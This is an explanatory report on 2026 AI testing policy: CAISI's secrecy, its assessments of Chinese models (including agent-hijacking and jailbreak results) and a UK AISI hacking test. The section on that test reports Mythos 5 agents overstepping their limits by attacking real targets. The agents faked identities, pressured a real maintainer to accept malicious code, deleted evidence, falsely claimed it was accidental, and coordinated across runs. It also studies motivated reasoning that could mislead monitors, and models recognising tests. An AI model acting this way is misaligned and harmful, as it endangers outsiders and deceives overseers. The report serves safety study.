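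Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what the policy was. The government quickly released 132 pages of records but had blacked out almost everything in them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published some of the pages on 15 September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

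Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that keeping the criteria among a few powerful officials and companies invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. The redactions are not evidence that either has happened, but they prevent outsiders from checking. Protect Democracy said it would keep using the lawsuit to seek the framework itself. Democrats in Congress were also still pressing the White House for the framework in early October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

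### What secrecy protects and what it costs

This kind of testing requires some secrecy, to keep the tasks out of later models' training data and to avoid giving attackers instructions. The NSA may also know about software flaws and foreign attack methods that it can use in a realistic test only if the test stays classified. A developer may also share more with a tester it trusts not to publish embarrassing results.

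These arguments are strongest for individual tasks and attack methods. They are weaker for general information about how the government tests, because outsiders can help find testers' mistakes. In the network's 2024 pilot, the institutes found their mistakes only by comparing code and logs.

The threshold for a covered frontier model could go wrong in a similar way. If the NSA's testers set a low token limit of the kind UK AISI has warned about, a capable model could fall below the threshold, and the government would have no reason to ask for early access. Other evaluators would probably notice such a limit in a published method, but when the method is classified, only the agencies' own staff and any developers and researchers with whom the NSA chooses to share its assessments are in a position to correct it.

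Secrecy also weakens CAISI's influence on companies. CAISI has no legal powers, so the prospect of an unfavourable public report is one of its few ways to put pressure on a company. A confidential finding can still lead to a fix, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but only if the company is willing.

The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison is imperfect because a report on a hacking test, unlike crash data, might well help an attacker. Still, an institute can publish its general method, the resources it gave the model and a summary of the results while withholding the tasks and the details of successful attacks. The American and British institutes did roughly this in 2024, and UK AISI still does. Security therefore doesn't seem to require a complete halt to CAISI's reports.

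### Proposals for an outside check

In the Federation of American Scientists' October paper, Mingyan Liu proposes changes that would leave the tests classified. She objects mainly that, under the order, the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model has met it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

Liu suggests that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Several already have secure buildings, staff who know AI and cybersecurity, and working relationships with the agencies involved. Government officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, where the government also gives the final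 authorisation.

She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The order contains no such criteria, although early access to a powerful model could be worth a lot to a company. Ropes & Gray also warned that the choice of partners could affect competition. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the hacking tests, so this proposal is compatible with the case for secrecy.

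The research centres would be independent of AI developers, since their contracts restrict outside work and they do not rely on AI companies for money. They would be less independent of the government. The Department of Defense, which Trump's order calls the Department of War, would appoint the assessors and already pays several of them, and the NSA is part of the same department. Liu acknowledges that an extra layer of review would take time and resources but considers this manageable. Even if the review worked well, other evaluators would learn little from it unless the assessors could publish some of their findings.

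Some senators want more than a voluntary scheme. Josh Hawley, a Republican, welcomed the order but said he would prefer to make reporting and monitoring compulsory through a bill he had introduced with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Other bills would give CAISI licensing powers. In October, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to adopt federal safety standards and independent testing. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they also wanted agencies to test more rigorously whether models can escape from sandboxes.

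### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

At a meeting with technology executives in late September 2026, Trump announced that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he also backed "tremendous self-regulation" by the industry, with the Justice Department and the FBI dealing with wrongdoing. That month his administration asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact, but did not say how it would monitor compliance.

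The State Department ordered its staff to use the new vocabulary in emails, speeches and official titles, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). CAISI's name also changed to include "Super Intelligence". This seems to have been mainly a change of wording, whereas the centre's 2025 renaming came with a new mandate.

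The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and Trump's "AI czar", made a larger change on 9 October. It announced that AI companies must immediately disclose security incidents involving their models and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the group said in a statement published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

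The statement followed a disclosure by Anthropic, which had discovered in late September that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. One model had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the State Department's website. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

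The statement is worded like a rule but lacks most of what would make one enforceable. It cites no law, does not define an incident, sets no deadline beyond "immediately" and names no penalties. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which may contain more detail. Companies still have reason to comply, because the administration can pressure them in other ways, as the June export order showed. One of the group's leaders is also the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

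The statement does not mention CAISI, and Anthropic took its disclosure to the Super Intelligence Force. Yet incident reports would help CAISI's testers check whether a model misbehaves in the same way under controlled conditions and see which dangers earlier tests had missed. CAISI would need prompt access to the reports to do this, and the statement does not provide for it.

Three days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move could help CAISI's findings reach policymakers quickly, especially while it has only an acting director. It would also give more direct control over the centre to Cairncross, who reportedly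 helped to stop its public reports.

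## American tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

After officials halted CAISI's public reports in June 2026, the centre still published test results, but only for Chinese models. It can test these without the developers' consent because companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers.

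A tester that has a model's weights can take as long as it likes, repeat any test and examine the model's internals. It can also publish harsh results without losing access. But CAISI still relied on American developers for part of the comparison, because its capability tests used non-public versions of American models with some safeguards switched off.

CAISI still depends on the US government. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate China's leading models and publish the results, and to assess "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI. So the administration had chosen the country and some of the harms before CAISI ran its tests.

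### The September 2025 report on DeepSeek

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, according to figures CAISI published that December. Of the American models shown, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights.

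| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |

DeepSeek was far behind in hacking, clearly behind in software, and close in general knowledge. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 in science and mathematics.

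CAISI found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

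CAISI also tested political content. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

### Later reports

CAISI has since published results for five more Chinese models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM.

| Published | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model at release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks for agents |
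| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months behind the leading models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall (6 months older) and to Opus 4.6 in hacking (4 months older) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the best American models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best at hacking of any model with downloadable weights |

The Kimi K2 report found that the model's agreement with Communist Party talking points depended heavily on the language of the question. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

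To evaluate DeepSeek V4, CAISI (2026) adapted a method from exam research that treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model gets an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results and converts the ability scores to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

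The "eight months behind" figure is an average over five fields, so it doesn't show how much V4's results vary between them. V4 solved 96% or 97% of the problems on each mathematics test, close to GPT-5.5, but only 32% of the hacking challenges, against GPT-5.5's 71%.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without stating a malicious purpose.

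CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an exploit. The institutes compared this with a 76.2% average for American models they did not name, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the British simulated break-in, in one of ten attempts, while the most capable models had managed six or seven.

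CAISI published its GLM-5.3 assessment on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The June halt therefore did not stop reports on Chinese models, at least through the summer. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications included new draft guidance but no newer assessment of a Chinese model.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models may be sound, but it has published so little about American models that the government has mostly publicised the weaknesses of foreign companies.

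### Objections and replies

The choice of comparison models affects the results. In 2025, a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could not choose GPT-5 or Opus 4. Of the American models CAISI tested, the realistic option for such a company was gpt-oss, which V3.1 beat on four of the six benchmarks in the table above. But CAISI's headline findings focused on the best American models.

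The finding that DeepSeek costs more has a similar problem, because it depended on a comparison with one small American model. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report explained this choice and its limits. For V4, CAISI said it excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and this time DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. This is some evidence that CAISI did not choose its comparisons to make American models look good.

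The security tests also compare different kinds of product. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters on and Chinese models without added filters. This comparison is fair for a user who downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no protection, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI warned might give different results.

Any buyer has reason to worry about an agent that gives away passwords, but some of the other harms CAISI tested for reflect American interests. CAISI looked for Chinese government narratives, but its published summaries describe no matching test for narratives that favour Washington, though a buyer in France or Kenya might want both. Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, objected that the 2025 findings did not explain which narratives CAISI had tested or how it judged accuracy. CAISI later referred readers to a section of its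 full report for the method, but the choice of narratives is still political.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick overstated the results when he announced the 2025 report, saying that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hacking results fit the first claim, but on the knowledge test V3.1 was only about one point behind the best American model. The second claim is about foreign AI in general, but all the foreign models CAISI tested for the report came from one company.

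CAISI's own work gives more reason for confidence. For V4, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, included private tests, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check for errors. CAISI's results placed V4 eight months behind American models, compared with about two months in DeepSeek's own figures. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai in the mathematics tests because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

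CAISI also disclosed a flaw in its testing that favoured an American model. NIST reported that CAISI staff checked transcripts from Cybench and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a task with an answer from the internet, but none for DeepSeek's R1 models. Cybench had 40 tasks, so the three cases could add at most 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score, far less than its lead of more than 33 points over V3.1.

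The later reports have weaknesses too. CAISI tested V4 on only one hacking benchmark and estimated the score from a subset of the tasks. For GLM-5.2, it published an ExploitBench score of 21.4% in one July report and 24% in the other, without explaining the difference.

### How far behind are open models?

UK AISI studied a similar question in July 2026 but grouped models by whether their weights can be downloaded instead of by nationality. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models at hacking. The institute sees this period as time for defenders to prepare. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

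The study used two kinds of test:

- **Short tasks.** Models attempted 70 tasks, ranging from non-expert to expert level, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, including Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- **Simulated networks.** Models attempted The Last Ones ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months earlier.

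UK AISI used these results to estimate a gap of 4 to 7 months. It had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4. In the simulated network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models even then. V4's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months. UK AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has only a few of them.

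UK AISI considers the token limit it used for the short tasks low for recent models. It repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, though they used different main benchmarks. For V4, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and the five-month estimate from UK AISI's short tasks could both be right, because CAISI averaged results across five fields and UK AISI tested only hacking.

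This agreement is not fully independent, because the institutes work together and use the same testing framework, so outside evidence helps. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI used the group's own index and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Japan's institute also published an evaluation in October, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

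Expressing a lag in months can make a large difference in ability look small. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with Mythos Preview's 57.2%. UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on the models chosen. In the British study, on tasks that both models solved every time, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, which is much cheaper than Opus 4.5, and found that V4 was at most 53% cheaper on any benchmark.

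### Effects on developers and buyers

There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer changed a model because of a CAISI report. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But critics told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that such protections are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. CAISI had reported weaknesses in GLM-5.2's safeguards a month earlier, but Z.ai had a separate reason for caution because it had trained GLM-5.3 to be good at hacking.

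American companies have kept adopting Chinese models. After a seven-month investigation with another House committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy. Companies liked that the models were cheap, performed nearly as well as the leading ones and could be freely customised. The committees want tougher policies, so they have reason to stress how far the models have spread. But they also found that no American open model met the market's demands on price and performance. A security warning is unlikely to change many purchases if buyers have no good substitute.

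The reports have had a clearer influence on politicians. In 2025 a congressman hoped that the DeepSeek report would help a bill to ban the company's products from government devices, and the House committees cited the GLM-5.3 finding in their report. CAISI may also gain more direct influence over federal purchases, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI systems before agencies buy them.

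## The UK cyber test that reached real targets, summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests were supposed to break into a simulated network but acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But the institute had itself given the agents internet access, and it paused its riskiest tests for about two months while it worked out how to run them more safely.

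### The attack

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the limits of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such "unsanctioned" actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
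| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. The agent invented several online identities, used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, and contacted real developers directly. After a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent removed evidence and claimed that it had included the code by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The maintainer refused the change.

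One agent also left public messages offering to work with agents in other runs, and some later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Mythos 5 acted against real targets in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort and the runs were not fully separate.

UK AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. By the time it was stopped, the agent had had time to respond to the public accusation, so an outsider may well have spotted the attack before the institute did.

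### Causes

No agent broke out of its sandbox. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute had accepted this risk with weaker models and admitted that it did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. Its other evaluations already had tighter network controls.

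In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to think it could solve the challenge only by going outside the limits of the task. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted against real targets. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction that had not been clearly necessary with earlier models.

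Two warnings came on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions. OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* gives the date), and UK AISI published its finding about cheating in its own cyber tests. Four days was probably too little time to redesign the test, though the institute could have postponed it.

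### Disclosure, pause and partial restart

UK AISI told GitHub about the attack before publishing its report, which came out a week after the discovery. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had interacted with. The institute also contacted other affected parties and worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them:

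- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving a test access to the internet, which had been the default in hacking tests. The simulated networks also get finer controls on what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring.** A system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design.** Staff assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

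*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a warning from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough". Whitehouse was speaking about AI in general, but his warning applied to UK AISI's own test. The NCSC then supported the institute's work on its security.

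On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made the three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this as the first phase, with more work to come. By December it was publishing results from Zero Energy (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra while UK AISI's riskiest tests were on hold. Before the model's release, the institute still tested whether Astra would attack outsiders. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so that nothing the agent did could reach a real person.

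### What the replays showed

On 23 October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had attacked a real maintainer. During the test, the model had called the people it was attacking "personas", so it might have mistaken them for part of the exercise.

On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its full record with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and corrected words that wrongly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. In some runs, Mythos 5 continued the task while a simulator supplied the results of its commands. In others, the researchers asked it directly about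 the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section with an explicit "DO NOT ATTACK" instruction, it continued in three of 25 runs. They counted either preparing or attempting an attack as continuing.

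That last result reflects on UK AISI's test as well as on the model, because the July test had no such prohibition. In the replay, a prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. The replay also included the 16 clarifications, so it does not show what a prohibition alone would have done, but a few more words in the original prompt might have prevented much of the trouble. The attack was not stopped in the other three runs, so testers can't rely on instructions alone. AISI (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

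Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files too. It sometimes treated the correct date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

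They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models that finish their tasks, even by drawing false conclusions. They could not test the idea because they had no detailed information about Anthropic's training. They also had to rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not show what drove its behaviour.

Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. UK AISI's live monitoring could have the same weakness if it depends on what a model writes. Network controls can block a connection whatever reason the model gives.

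The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
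|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
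| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. If practical obstacles were the main reason GPT-5.5 failed, a more capable model with similar training might get past them. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because its record reached the length limit in 153 of 200 runs.

Replacing the real internet with a simulation made these tests safer but harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. The newer Anthropic models' reasoning often raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs, so some of the apparent improvement since that model may come from newer models recognising the test.

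### How Anthropic's account compares

Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. It agrees with UK AISI that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Neither organisation put all the blame on the other. UK AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

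Both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected the test. Järviniemi and colleagues did not think their evidence could settle this. Anthropic knows much more about how it trained the models, but it has a commercial interest in showing that its training works. Tests that newer models do not detect would provide better evidence for either explanation.

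The agreement between the studies is useful, but they were not fully independent, because the two teams worked closely together and discussed their findings. UK AISI also used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models it was testing, to run the simulations and classify the results.

The incident does not seem to have reduced UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models. In August, the institute was reading a smaller Anthropic model's summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning. At one point the smaller model apparently refused to continue, writing that it would not help with plans for deception and break-ins. For the October study, UK AISI had access to the full reasoning of every model it analysed. It could also test Mythos 5.1 without its hacking filters, although Anthropic had not given the institute that model before launch.

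### Holding the tester to account

UK AISI disclosed its failure quickly and included embarrassing details, such as the faulty prompts and the lack of live monitoring. It also admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding. But it was generous to itself in presenting the incident as an example of exposing dangerous behaviour in "a controlled evaluation", since the agents had access to the live internet and people outside the institute stopped the worst attempt.

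Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed three in July but missed a fourth, from January, in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth in August, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. UK AISI found its own incident within days and also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a single search can miss incidents.

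UK AISI compares less well on prevention. Anthropic's models had been told they were offline, and they reached the internet because of a mistake in an outside partner's set-up. UK AISI had chosen to give its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same contrast. The institute now advises developers on how to control risks while they build and test models, and companies are more likely to take that advice from a tester with a good security record. Its record would matter even more if the law required companies to hand over their models.

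The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the United States, Forkast reported, Representative Ted Lieu used the findings to argue for passing his AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year.

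It is unclear which department was responsible for UK AISI at the time. The Record reported in August that the Cabinet Office now oversees the institute, but *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) placed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as did the institute's website in October. The Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking, and whether affected parties were considering legal action.

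UK AISI largely controlled the response. It set the conditions for restarting its tests and announced that it had met them. The NCSC contributed expertise from outside the institute, but it is also part of the government. The most independent check is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator that was also examining Anthropic's incidents. But UK AISI invited METR and negotiated the scope of the review with it, and METR builds its own testing platform on the institute's software. In late October, UK AISI was still arranging METR's access to the transcripts.

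## The American request to keep new models from British testers, autumn 2026

In September 2026, while UK AISI was still making its hacking tests safer, it lost early access to at least one of the most capable American models, reportedly because the White House had asked for American agencies to test new models first. The Trump administration had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, and the institute has since tested a new Anthropic model before release. The dispute intensified a British debate about whether developers should be legally required to submit their models.

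### From the first refusal to the reported reversal

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The model had relaxed safeguards and only approved partners could use it, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to American testing bodies but not to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) noted that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic had announced that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic.

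OpenAI acted differently that week. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after UK AISI had tested it.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Donald Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York the same day. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped to stop CAISI's public reports in June.

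A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

This reason makes more sense for Mythos 5.1, which few people could use, than for a model about to be released to the public. Attackers would soon be able to use a public model whether or not British testers had seen it, and a British test might find faults in its safeguards before attackers found them.

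The White House had asked for a delay, so UK AISI could in principle have tested each model after the Americans. But an American review can last up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, and outside testers sometimes get only a few days before a launch, so a delay could easily leave no time for a British review.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work but gave no reason for it.

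### How much is confirmed

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI | Press report; the institute's head acknowledged the lack of access |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI release new models | Public launches |
| 22 September | The companies withhold these models from UK AISI before release | Press reports; neither company confirmed it |
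| Reported 24 September | The White House asks for American tests first | Unnamed sources, including an American and a British official |
| Reported 11 October | The White House drops the request | One newspaper |
| By early December | UK AISI tests Mythos 5.2 before release | UK AISI's own report |

The evidence for the request is fairly strong, although nobody has confirmed it under their own name. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The evidence for the reversal is weaker. Reuters attributed it entirely to The Telegraph, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

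The date of the request is not public, so it is unclear whether the White House made it before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, and the company declined to comment. A request is the more likely explanation for the withholding, because Anthropic mentioned coordination with the US government in its announcement, but the company could have decided on its own.

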